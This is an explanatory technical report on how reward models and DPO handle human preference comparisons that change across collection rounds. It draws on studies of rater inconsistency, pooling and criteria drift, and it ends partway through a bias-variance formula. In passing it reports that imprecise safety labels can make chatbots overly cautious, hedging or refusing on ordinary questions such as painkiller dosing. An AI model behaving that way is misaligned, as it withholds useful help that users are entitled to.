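# Training AI systems on human preferences that change over time

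## How human comparisons train an AI system, and how they can change

Developers train AI chatbots partly on preference comparisons, which are human judgments about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. They gather these comparisons in batches (here called collection rounds) and usually retrain the model after each one. The most common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the comparisons to learn how to score responses, then trains the chatbot to produce responses that score well. People's judgments can change between rounds, but standard versions of RLHF have no way to represent this.

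Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether she can take a common painkiller after two glasses of wine. Response A is little more than advice to ask a pharmacist. Response B lists which painkillers carry a risk and at what dose. In each of the first four collection rounds, about 70% of raters prefer the cautious Response A, but in the fifth only 40% do. The developer now has to train one model on all five rounds, even though the fifth differs from the rest. People may have grown used to chatbots and lost patience with hedging. Or the developer may have hired different raters, or told the old ones to treat needless caution as a fault.

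The numbers are invented, but developers do face this problem. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, reports that human safety data collected under imprecise instructions can make a model overly cautious, and that such data goes out of date as guidelines and user behaviour change. In one of the paper's experiments, some raters favoured responses about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. Fixing such faults often means relabelling old data or buying new data.

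### From a rater's choice to a trained model

OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), are an early example of the whole process. The researchers hired about 40 contractors and first fine-tuned GPT-3 on example responses that the contractors had written. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 comparisons, so each ranking produced between 6 and 36. The researchers used these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives any response a score, and then trained the chatbot to produce responses that score highly. In this last step the chatbot is called the policy, which means a rule that gives each possible response to a prompt a probability.

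Getting from choices to scores takes an assumption about how the choices arise. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two responses, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B. The function r gives each response its score, and σ, the logistic function, turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the scores are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of preferring A. If A is the cautious answer, a 70% preference for it means its score is about 0.85 higher than B's, and a 40% preference means its score is about 0.41 lower.

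A reward model's predicted preferences depend only on the differences between the scores it gives to responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding the same amount to every response's score leaves these predictions unchanged. A developer who trains a new reward model each year therefore cannot learn much from a drop in the cautious answer's score alone, and has to check whether its lead over the direct answer has changed.

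The function r takes only a prompt and a response, so its score can't depend on when the judgment was made. In the painkiller case, the difference r(x,A) − r(x,B) would have to be 0.85 for the early rounds and −0.41 for the latest, but it can have only one value. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) add the time of the judgment, t, and write the score as r(x, A, t). They observe that without t, a real change in preference looks like errors in the labels.

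To fit the reward model, developers choose its parameters φ (the numbers inside the network) so as to make this loss as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

𝒟 is the dataset of comparisons, y_w is the response the rater preferred, y_l is the other response, and 𝔼 is an average over the dataset. The term inside the brackets is the log of the probability that the reward model assigned to the rater's actual choice. A comparison adds about 0.1 to the total before averaging if that probability was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Each entry in 𝒟 is a prompt with two responses and a verdict, again without a date, so a verdict from three years ago counts as much as one from last week.

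The policy comes next. Writing π_θ for the policy, with parameters θ, the RLHF objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part is the average score of the responses y that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, usually the model before this stage of training. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and equals zero when they match. The positive number β sets the size of the penalty per unit of divergence. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is accurate only for responses similar to those it learned from, and because without it the policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

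This step can also magnify a modest majority. The policy that maximises the objective has an exact form,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,r_\phi(x,y)\Big)$$

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. If the reference model is equally likely to give either painkiller answer and β is 1, a 70% preference for the cautious one leads to a policy that favours it 7 to 3, like the raters. With β at 0.1 the odds become roughly 4,800 to 1. A 40% preference with the same β gives odds of about 58 to 1 for the direct answer. So the behaviour of the finished chatbot can turn on which round the reward model happens to reflect. The objective contains no date either: r_φ stays fixed while the policy trains, and the penalty is the same whether or not people still like what the reference model does.

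Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula for the best policy around, so that the score becomes β log(π*/π_ref) plus a term in Z(x). That term is the same for both responses to a prompt, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model takes the difference. Putting the result into the reward-model loss gives a loss for the policy itself:

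$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho_\theta(x,y_w)}{\rho_\theta(x,y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad \rho_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The ratio ρ_θ is above one when the policy gives a response a higher probability than the reference model does, and the other symbols keep their meanings. Relative to the reference model, training raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. The adjustment is larger the more wrongly the policy currently ranks the pair, regardless of the comparison's age. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes the outcome of both methods as a "static snapshot of preferences", which the deployed model keeps following while its users change.

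### Why the comparisons come in rounds

One reason is commercial. *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF, describes how laboratories buy comparisons from specialist vendors. For subjects in high demand, such as mathematics and coding, buyers have to book weeks ahead. A typical contract covers six weeks, with a delivery every week. Buyer and vendor use the first weeks to settle what the task is, and the buyer expects to discard more of those early batches than of the later ones. Even within a single contract, raters can therefore work under somewhat different instructions.

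A technical reason matters more over the long run. Comparisons teach a model most when the responses come from that model or a close relative, because each model family has its own habits of phrasing and its own mistakes. When a new version appears, the old comparisons lose some of their value, and the developer wants raters to judge the new version's responses. The InstructGPT researchers noted that they could keep collecting comparisons on the current best policy and using them to train a new reward model and a new policy, though most of their comparisons came from the models they had trained on written examples. Lambert counts 14 stages of data collection for Meta's Llama 2.

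A later Meta project did this routinely. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model, built between January 2024 and September 2025 and used on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger from July 2024. After releasing a version, the team sampled new conversations from its users and testers, had annotators judge responses, trained Bradley-Terry reward models and trained the next version. Companies also retrain commercial chatbots when the rules for how they should behave change. Mu and colleagues treat it as normal for a company to periodically fine-tune its model to match an updated specification of those rules.

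### What can differ between two rounds

When 70% of verdicts favour caution in one round and 40% in another, several different things could be responsible. It helps to write down what the percentage is. Let A always stand for the more cautious response of a pair. The share of verdicts for A that a developer should expect in round t is

$$S_t = \mathbb{E}_{(x,A,B)\sim Q_t,\; i\sim W_t}\big[\,p_{i,t}(A \succ B \mid x, g_t)\,\big]$$

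where Q_t is the mix of prompts and response pairs in that round, W_t the pool of raters, g_t the guidelines they work under, and p_{i,t} the probability that rater i, at that time and under those guidelines, picks A. Any of these can move. The observed share also wobbles around S_t by chance.

| What differs | Example | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| Response noise | A rater who picks the cautious answer seven times in ten picks the direct one today | Nothing beneath the answers |
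| A person's changed view | A rater comes to trust chatbots on medicines and now wants a straight answer | The preference itself (p) |
| The pool of raters | Nurses replace members of the public | Only who is sampled (W) |
| The guidelines | New instructions treat needless hedging as a fault | The standard for judging (g); raters' own tastes may be as before |
| The prompts | The new round has more questions about cooking and fewer about medicines | Only what is sampled (Q) |
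| The responses | The newer policy's direct answers contain fewer mistakes | Only what is sampled (Q) |

Response noise alone can produce a large swing when the sample is small. If ten raters each have a steady 70% chance of picking the cautious answer, four or fewer will pick it in about one round in twenty. People answer inconsistently over time, and *Moral Change or Noise? (2025)* found significantly higher error rates in models trained on the less stable participants.

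A changed view is different, because the person would now give the new answer more often than before. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment on how beliefs affect such judgments. The 259 participants compared pairs of driving videos in which one car drove faster and the other left more room for error. The researchers used priming to change what some participants believed about the self-driving system's abilities. They concluded that it is possible in theory to change people's preferences to fit what the system can do. Son and colleagues list new information and social influence among the ordinary causes of preference change. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences drift even during labelling.

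Changing who is in the pool of raters can produce the same results as raters changing their minds. Suppose one group picks the cautious answer 80% of the time and another picks it 30% of the time. If the first group makes up four fifths of the pool, the overall share is 70%. If it makes up one fifth, the share is 40%. These are the figures from the painkiller case, but here nobody has changed their mind. Stable differences of this sort seem to be common. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025) re-examined part of a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic. They traced 29% of the low-agreement cases to different criteria (some people want a direct answer, others a follow-up question), 37% to different thresholds for the same criterion, and 2% to plain mistakes. This was a qualitative study of a subset of one dataset, so the exact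 shares may not carry over to others.

Preference drift is a change over time in the underlying probability that one response is preferred to another. Son and colleagues count a change in the demographics of the people consulted as one cause. This is correct for the pool as a whole, because its average probability has changed. Whether the change matters to the developer depends on why the pool changed. The new raters may represent the chatbot's users better if those users have changed in the same way. But if the developer only switched vendors, it learns nothing about its users from the shift.

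Guidelines are hard to classify because they change the question that raters answer. Under new guidelines, a rater can judge the same pair differently even though her own taste hasn't changed. Nie and colleagues kept two questions throughout, on whether a response wrongly refused a request and whether it repeated a stock pattern, but revised others as the product gained features and new failures came to light. Within one study, the InstructGPT researchers put helpfulness first in training, then asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. It would be a mistake to pool those verdicts and interpret the difference as a change in the raters' preferences.

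Prompts often change when the raters do. Yeh and colleagues cite research by Kirk and others, who found that older people were more likely than younger ones to bring up elections and travel with a chatbot, and that women and non-binary people discussed LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. So where raters write their own prompts, hiring different people changes the topics as well as the judgments. The responses also change with every retraining. A rater who always wanted the most direct answer she could trust may have chosen cautious answers in the early rounds only because the direct ones were unreliable. Better direct answers also change which distinctions the reward model has to learn.

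A developer facing the fifth round therefore has to decide whether the preference has changed and whether the system should follow the change. Evidence about raters, prompts and repeated answers can help with the first decision but cannot settle the second. People may have come to prefer direct medical answers because the answers improved, or because months of talking to a confident chatbot made them less cautious, and the comparisons could look identical in both cases. Tomašev and colleagues, who argue for systems that adapt, concede that their model does not separate adaptive change from harmful change, and that holding to older preferences may sometimes protect people. A developer can also have good reason to change the system when nobody has changed their mind, for instance after correcting a bad guideline.

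## How often people reverse their own judgments

Researchers measure how steady a person's judgments are by repeating a comparison without announcing it. These deliberate repeats are called anchor comparisons. Widely used preference datasets rarely include them, so the evidence comes from a few small experiments. The most careful of these tested judgments about kidney allocation rather than chatbots.

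The largest experiment covered here is in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Participants read descriptions of two hypothetical patients and chose which should receive the only available kidney. The descriptions listed eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, time on the waiting list, dependent children, drinking before diagnosis and past violent crimes. Participants were invited to five sessions, on average about 45 hours apart. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, so anyone who finished all five sessions answered each of them ten times. The order of the features and the side of the screen each patient appeared on were randomised to make repeats harder to recognise. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, the results cover the 404 who completed at least three sessions. Only 132 completed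 all five.

For a scenario S and a person i, response stability is

$$RS(S;i) = \frac{\text{number of times } i \text{ gave their most frequent answer to } S}{\text{number of times } i \text{ saw } S}$$

Response stability (RS) is the share of a person's answers that match their usual one, and it lies between 0.5 and 1. Response instability, 1 − RS, is the share that differ. (The paper's wording describes RS as the share that differ, but its formula and the range it gives both fit the share that match.) Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%, depending on the scenario.

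These percentages are easy to underrate because the scale stops at 50%. Someone who tossed a coin for each of ten answers would score about 38% on average, since chance usually produces more of one answer than the other. An instability of 20% is therefore about halfway between perfect consistency and guessing. The instability percentage is also lower than the rate at which two answers to the same question disagree. If a person departs from her usual answer with a constant probability e, two of her answers disagree when exactly one of them is a departure, which has probability 2e(1 − e). That is 11% of pairs at 6% instability and 32% at 20%.

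### Close calls

The kidney scenarios varied in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and people were most consistent on these. In the two hardest, four features favoured each patient.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), a smaller, earlier study by some of the same researchers, reports two experiments in which people repeatedly chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each experiment had up to ten sessions over two weeks, and the analysis covered 19 people in the first and 52 in the second. In the second, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. Only five of the 52 answered all six comparisons the same way every time. Across both experiments, the paper's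 tables show people departing from their usual answer in 5% to 14% of responses to controversial cases, while its abstract gives 10% to 18%.

The evidence goes against carelessness as the explanation for these reversals. After each choice in the second experiment, a window asked people to confirm it, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. On the controversial comparisons, they also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, with a median of 8 seconds against 6 when they gave it. The number of features to keep in mind did not explain much either, since the patients differed on five features in all three hard comparisons and in one of the easy ones. The best predictor was how nearly the two patients tied according to the person's own priorities, which the researchers estimated from all of that person's choices. The larger study found the same pattern, and also found more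 instability among people who took more features into account.

Under the standard Bradley-Terry model, a choice is less predictable the closer the two options' scores are. People who reverse themselves on close calls are therefore behaving as the model predicts, provided that the gap between the scores stays the same. How often they reverse themselves also shows how close the call is. A developer who collects each verdict only once can't see this frequency for an individual rater, so a firm preference and a near tie both enter the dataset as a single choice of A over B.

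### Changed answers and changed rules

Wavering answers can come from a person whose priorities never move. The reverse can also happen: someone might answer six repeated questions the same way every time while changing how much weight she gives to, say, past crimes in other cases. To look for changes of the second kind, the researchers behind *Moral Change or Noise?* fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 choices in each session. They then had the models from two different sessions predict 10,000 random comparisons and measured how often the predictions matched, correcting for chance:

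$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here p_obs is the share of predictions that match and p_exp is the share that would match by chance. Model stability (MS) is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It fell slightly as the time between sessions grew, with a correlation of −0.12.

The level of this measure is hard to interpret, because 60 choices give limited information about someone's priorities. To test how much this matters, Boerstler and colleagues simulated a judge that always applied a fixed rule. In the second experiment, for example, it prioritized the longest wait, then the most dependents, and so on. They gave it the same comparisons as the participants and fitted models to its sessions in the same way. Two such models agreed on only 88% to 90% of all possible comparisons, compared with 80% to 85% for real people. More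 than half of the apparent instability in people's decision rules could therefore be fitting error, and ordinary response noise would account for some of the rest. Correcting for chance does not remove either source of error.

The small negative correlation is more informative than the level. Fitting error and response noise should be about the same whether two sessions are two days apart or eight, so a decline with time suggests that something about the person changed. They could have grown tired of the task or changed their view of who deserves a kidney.

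The researchers also divided people at the median on both measures, which gave four groups.

| Answers to repeated comparisons | Fitted decision rule | People | How the rule developed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started simple and became simpler |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Started more complex and became simpler |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with large changes in their weights |

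Each measure is split at the median, so about half of the participants count as unstable on it, however steady people are in general. The two measures correlate at 0.65, so most people were either stable on both or unstable on both. Noisy answers alone would produce some of that correlation, because a model fitted to erratic choices will also be erratic.

The researchers report that the change in feature weights grew strongly across sessions for the last group. But their measure adds up the squared changes from one session to the next, so it can only grow, and only the size of the total is informative about these people. The simplification in the first two groups is more interesting but more ambiguous. People might have grown tired and stopped reading every line, or they might have worked out what mattered to them. A developer would need to respond differently in each case, and the researchers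 say that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right.

### How far noisy answers limit prediction

The same study trained AI models on these choices. Each participant got a separate small neural network, built on the Bradley-Terry model and trained on 80% of their comparisons. On the remaining 20%, the networks' error rate was 0.16 higher for the group with unstable answers and unstable rules than for the group stable on both. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small, older language model, on half of everyone's choices pooled together. The gap between the same two groups was only 0.05 for this model, but it made more errors than the individual networks in every group.

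It would be natural to read the 0.16 as the price of ignoring changes in preference, but much of it may be a limit that no model could beat. Suppose a model knows exactly which patient a person usually favours. It will still be wrong whenever she departs from her usual answer. More generally, let e be her instability and q the share of comparisons on which the model is mistaken about her usual answer. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model's error rate is

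$$q(1-e) + (1-q)e = q + (1-2q)\,e$$

If two groups had instabilities of 5% and 20% (figures chosen only for illustration), a model with q = 0 would have an error rate 0.15 higher on the second group. That is nearly the whole observed gap, even though nobody has changed their mind. A pooled model learns something like the average person's priorities, so it will often be wrong about an individual's. If its q is 0.3, the gap between the groups shrinks to 0.06, close to the figure for GPT-2. Response noise alone could therefore produce both results, but other causes may contribute. Noise in the training answers also makes a person's priorities harder to learn, and the least stable people used the most complicated rules. The study does not measure how much of the error comes from each cause.

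A better test of change is to train on one session and see whether predictions get worse as time passes. For the least stable group they did in three cases out of four, when the network had learned from the first, third or fourth session. The trend after training on the second session just missed significance. (The appendix at one point names the first, second and fourth sessions instead, but its own regression table agrees with the main text.)

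The effect is fairly small. By that table's coefficients, a network trained on the first session gets about 4 percentage points worse for the least stable people between the 10th and 240th later comparisons, and about 2 points worse for the most stable. The two groups were already about 10 points apart at the start of the next session. Over a week or so, how erratic a person was mattered much more than how old the training data was.

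### Repeated judgments of chatbot answers

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a task that is closer to how companies collect feedback than choosing between kidney patients. 87 people compared pairs of replies to queries from their own ChatGPT histories, where one reply drew on stored personal information and the other did not. Ten of them came back three days later and judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 cases, or 68%. They stuck with their first choice 74% of the time when they had called it "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

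If every judgment were equally unstable, 68% agreement would correspond to an instability of 20%, the top of the range for the kidney dilemmas. If some judgments were certain and the rest were coin tosses, it would correspond to 32%. Under either assumption, people choosing between chatbot replies look at least as inconsistent as people facing hard moral dilemmas. The comparison is rough because ten people is a very small sample, and because participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the 24 mismatches may be moves to a tie rather than reversals.

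Because the "slightly better" verdicts were so unreliable, the team evaluated its reward model only on the "much better" ones, where the model predicted 72.8% of choices correctly. With 74% test-retest agreement, and leaving ties aside, the best possible accuracy is between 74% and 85%. It is 85% if the inconsistency is spread evenly across pairs and 74% if it is concentrated in coin-toss cases. The model may therefore be about 1 point below the best possible accuracy or about 12. Two repeats of each pair cannot distinguish these possibilities, but three or four would help.

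In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, and later showed them some pairs again in reversed order. In 24 repeats for each kind of rating, people gave the same number 16 times for overall similarity (67%), 18 times for similarity of form (75%) and 19 times for similarity of meaning (79%). These rates are not far from the figures for preferences, but no rating moved by more than one point.

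So the raters were consistent if near misses count as agreement, but only moderately consistent if they don't. Preference comparisons don't allow for near misses. When someone likes two replies almost equally, a shift that small is enough to reverse their choice, and the dataset then records opposite judgments. Raters can also check similarity against the text in front of them, while a preference depends partly on what the person wants from an answer that day.

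### Answers with no preference behind them

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, question the assumption, made throughout this report so far, that a person has a preference and reports it imperfectly. They draw on a long tradition of survey research that began with the political scientist Philip Converse. In 1964, he found that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart, and he concluded that they had no opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues think the same thing happens when companies ask for feedback on chatbots. They sort responses into four kinds, using examples from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, they found that one person had given identical replies from the same model to the same prompt scores at least 15 points apart.

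| Kind of response | What lies behind it | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | A friendly reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment assembled on the spot from whatever stands out | A neutral reply on whether Kanye is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 | Ask in a better way and interpret with caution |
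| Measurement artifact | Confusion, inattention or a faulty task | A reply that merely repeated the prompt scored 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, perhaps not yet settled | Agreement with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

The distinctions are useful because they lead to different remedies. Someone who scores the reply about Kanye differently on two days may find it balanced on one day and evasive on the other. A developer could learn from both reactions by asking about balance and helpfulness separately. Splitting the question in a similar way would not make the scores for "Hello" useful.

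The 44 cases in the table cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because the researchers selected them for their clashing scores and left out repeats where the scores were close. The 57% that count as non-attitudes are a share of these clashes, not of all feedback. The researchers also assigned the categories themselves, by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about such content. They classified all 18 clashes over greetings and other generic exchanges as non-attitudes, but this result follows largely from how they defined the category. They acknowledge that other people might classify borderline cases differently and that nobody can observe the raters' thoughts directly.

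The paper's broader figures for inconsistency have problems too. In its main analysis, the same person's ratings of two similar prompts differed by 15 points or more in 20% of the PRISM pairs. A later check with the same similarity threshold but far more pairs gives 55%, and the paper does not reconcile the two figures. Both also include pairs in which the chatbot's replies differed, and a person who scores different replies differently has not contradicted herself.

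There is clearer evidence that wording affects people's judgments. In PluriHarms, a dataset where 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. In 17% of cases, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls the maximum score and a rephrased version zero. This evidence comes from only three pairs, which a single researcher judged equivalent. Still, new collection rounds usually contain new prompts, so a trivial difference in phrasing between rounds could look like a change in what people find harmful.

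### Filtering out inconsistent raters

The paper claims that removing inconsistent raters reverses the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers measured consistency without repeating questions. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm or privacy, measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme, and divided this by the variation expected from random sets of the same person's ratings. They counted a ratio well below 1 as consistent. They then repeatedly drew groups of five raters from everyone, from the more consistent half, and from the less consistent half, and compared the majority verdicts.

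Variation within a theme is weak evidence that a rater is unreliable. Some privacy questions are worse than others, and a careful rater who distinguishes between them will vary more than one who marks them all as severe. The more consistent half of raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this to mean that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. It could equally mean that their filter removes lenient people, and that verdicts change because their point of view is missing. Asking raters the same questions again could show which explanation is right. The size of the effect is also uncertain. The appendix reports 17 changed verdicts with only the more consistent raters and 11 with only the less consistent ones, but does not show how these lead to 18.6%. The researchers leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

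They also answer several objections, including that better noise models could account for all this, for example by giving each rater a separate reliability. They reply that the four kinds of response need different treatment, and that standard noise models are worst at handling errors that tend in one direction. The first point is persuasive, but the second depends on the link with leniency and has the same weakness.

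Symmetric errors average out over many raters, but raters without a preference still pull the overall result toward an even split. If a third of raters answer at random and 70% of the others prefer the cautious reply, the overall share preferring it is 63%. That share would be lower in a later batch with more raters answering at random, even if nobody's preference had changed.

The researchers note that people who pass attention checks still judge inconsistently, which suggests that inattention is not the only cause. The slower reversals in the kidney experiments also suggest this. The researchers estimate that repeating 5% of a 10,000-judgment task would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per rater, which is enough to catch someone who answers nearly at random but gives only a rough estimate for anyone else. With 20 repeats, a measured disagreement rate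 of 20% has a standard error of about 9 points. They agree that it is an open question whether these problems are common in practice or make much difference to finished models.

### Standards that form during grading

Raters can also become inconsistent because they learn what they want by looking at examples. Shreya Shankar and colleagues described this effect, which they called criteria drift, in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), a study of people building automatic checks on language model output. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading helped them decide what the criteria should be. Some criteria depended on the particular outputs they had seen.

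A rater in the painkiller example might begin with no view about how long a warning should be. After thirty replies that all end with the same paragraph of disclaimers, she starts to mark such replies down. Her later verdicts are better informed, but a developer who compares them with her earlier ones sees only that she has contradicted herself. Her ratings now depend on the order in which she reads the replies and on the model that wrote them, because each new version has new patterns for her to notice. Nie and colleagues went through a similar process as a team when they revised their annotation questions as new failures emerged.

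Criteria drift should produce a different pattern of reversals from response noise. If a rater repeats her first thirty comparisons at the end of the day, noise will produce reversals in both directions, while a new dislike of disclaimers will turn most of them against responses with disclaimers. Telling the two apart reliably takes more data than this, and a later section covers the methods. The participants who simplified their rules over several kidney sessions may have experienced something like criteria drift, though fatigue is also a possible explanation.

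### Months and years

These experiments were too short to show much of a slow change in preferences. People who completed all five sessions of the large kidney study took a little over eight days on average, Boerstler and colleagues followed participants for two weeks, and the test of chatbot replies had a gap of three days. If the share of people who favour cautious medical answers fell steadily from 70% to 40% over a year, it would fall by less than one percentage point in eight days. That change would be too small to distinguish from the 6% to 20% of answers that differ from the usual one anyway.

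Asking participants to judge kidney patients five times in a week also leaves out the causes of slow change, such as months of relying on a chatbot, news of a medical scandal or a shift in friends' opinions. The participants who stay to the end may also be unusual. In the larger study, two thirds of the people who passed the attention checks never completed a third session, and nobody knows whether they would have been less consistent than those who did.

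Longer gaps between questions would not be enough by themselves to identify lasting change. Converse's respondents had months between interviews, and he thought their answers changed because they had no opinion, not because they had changed their minds. Researchers can't distinguish the two with only one answer from each date. A study of lasting change would need several answers from each person within a few days, then several more from the same people a year later, so that researchers could compare the change over the year with the ordinary variation at each date.

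## What a reward model learns when rounds of feedback disagree

A standard reward model can give each pair of responses only one score difference, so when rounds of feedback disagree, it learns their average, weighted by the number of labels in each round. That average can be far from what people prefer now. Training only on the newest round avoids this problem but causes others.

### The pooled average

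Suppose raters compare the same two answers in several rounds. In round t they give n_t labels, and a share p_t of these prefer A. Write d for A's score minus B's. Adding up the reward-model loss over all the labels gives

$$L(d) = -\sum_t n_t\big[\,p_t\log\sigma(d) + (1-p_t)\log(1-\sigma(d))\,\big], \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = \sum_t n_t\big(\sigma(d)-p_t\big)$$

At the minimum the slope is zero, so

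$$\sigma(d^*) = \frac{\sum_t n_t\,p_t}{\sum_t n_t} = \bar p, \qquad d^* = \log\frac{\bar p}{1-\bar p}$$

What the reward model learns depends only on the total number of labels for each answer, not on the order of the rounds. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove a general version of this result in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preferences are closest, in Kullback-Leibler divergence, to the shares in the data.

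In a more extreme version of the painkiller case, 80% of raters prefer the cautious Answer A in each of the first four rounds, but only 30% do in the fifth. The rounds are of equal size, so the pooled share is 70%, and the reward model learns to score A 0.85 higher than the other answer. A model fitted only to the fifth round would score A 0.85 lower. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.5, a policy that began at 50:50 moves to about 84:16 in favour of A under the pooled scores, but would move to about 16:84 under the current raters' scores.

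The reward model predicts that 30% of labels will favour B in every round. The actual share was 20% in the early rounds and 70% in the fifth, but the model can only represent this difference as randomness in people's answers. The usual checks would not alert the developer. The average loss is 0.61, exactly what it would be if raters had preferred A 70% of the time throughout. The model picks the preferred answer 70% of the time on a random sample held back from all five rounds, but only 30% of the time on the fifth round alone.

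The error is also slow to disappear. If every later round also came out at 30%, the pooled share would fall to 50% after five more rounds, and the ranking would reverse after a sixth. One round with five times as many labels would have the same effect as those five, so how quickly the system follows a change depends partly on how much feedback the developer buys. Giving old rounds less weight shortens the delay, as a later section shows for this example.

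Son and colleagues produced the same failure in a simulation. They assigned comparisons from a public dataset at random to 100 time steps, then used one reward model to label those before a change point and another to label the rest. In the most extreme case, the two models' labels differed on every pair and the switch came at step 81, so 80% of the training labels contradicted current preferences. Ordinary DPO learned the old preferences. When most pairs had flipped and the switch came late, ordinary DPO was as much as 20 percentage points less accurate than a method that favoured recent labels. When 70% of pairs or fewer had flipped, the two methods did about equally well, so pooling may do little harm when the change is modest. But the labels came from reward models, and people's preferences probably don't change so abruptly or so uniformly.

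The result is harder to predict when a prompt has more than two responses. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study reward models whose input omits something that affects people's judgments. One of their examples is the date of the comparison. They prove that such a model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average chance of beating the others.

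Under this rule, a response's rank depends on which other responses it competes with. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) describes two equally large groups with opposite tastes. When a third response goes from 2% to 4% of the responses sampled for comparison, DPO reverses its ranking of the other two, although nobody's preferences have changed. Each new version of a chatbot produces a different mix of responses, so a new round of feedback could reverse a ranking even if its raters have the same tastes as earlier raters.

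### Training only on the newest round

A developer could avoid old preferences by training only on the latest round, but random variation between rounds could then change what the system learns. Suppose 55% of people prefer A to B, this never changes, and each round has 100 labels. About 13% of rounds will show a majority for B by chance, and a system trained only on one of those rounds would favor B. Over ten rounds, the chance of this happening at least once is about three in four. Pooling five rounds cuts the chance of a false majority to about 1%.

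The policy step can amplify these reversals. With β at 0.1, a true share of 55% for A leads to a policy that gives A 88% of the time. If the share in one round is 45%, a policy trained on that round gives A 12% of the time. Users would see the chatbot go from usually giving A to rarely giving it because ten raters out of 100 happened to answer differently.

Both kinds of error appear in one formula. Let p̂_k be the share preferring A in the last k rounds, with n labels in each, and let p_T be the true share now. If the labels are independent, the expected squared error is

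$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p_k - p_T)^2\big] = \underbrace{(\bar p_k - p_T)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{k^2 n}\sum_{t=T-k+1}^{T} p_t(1-p_t)}_{\text{variance}}$$

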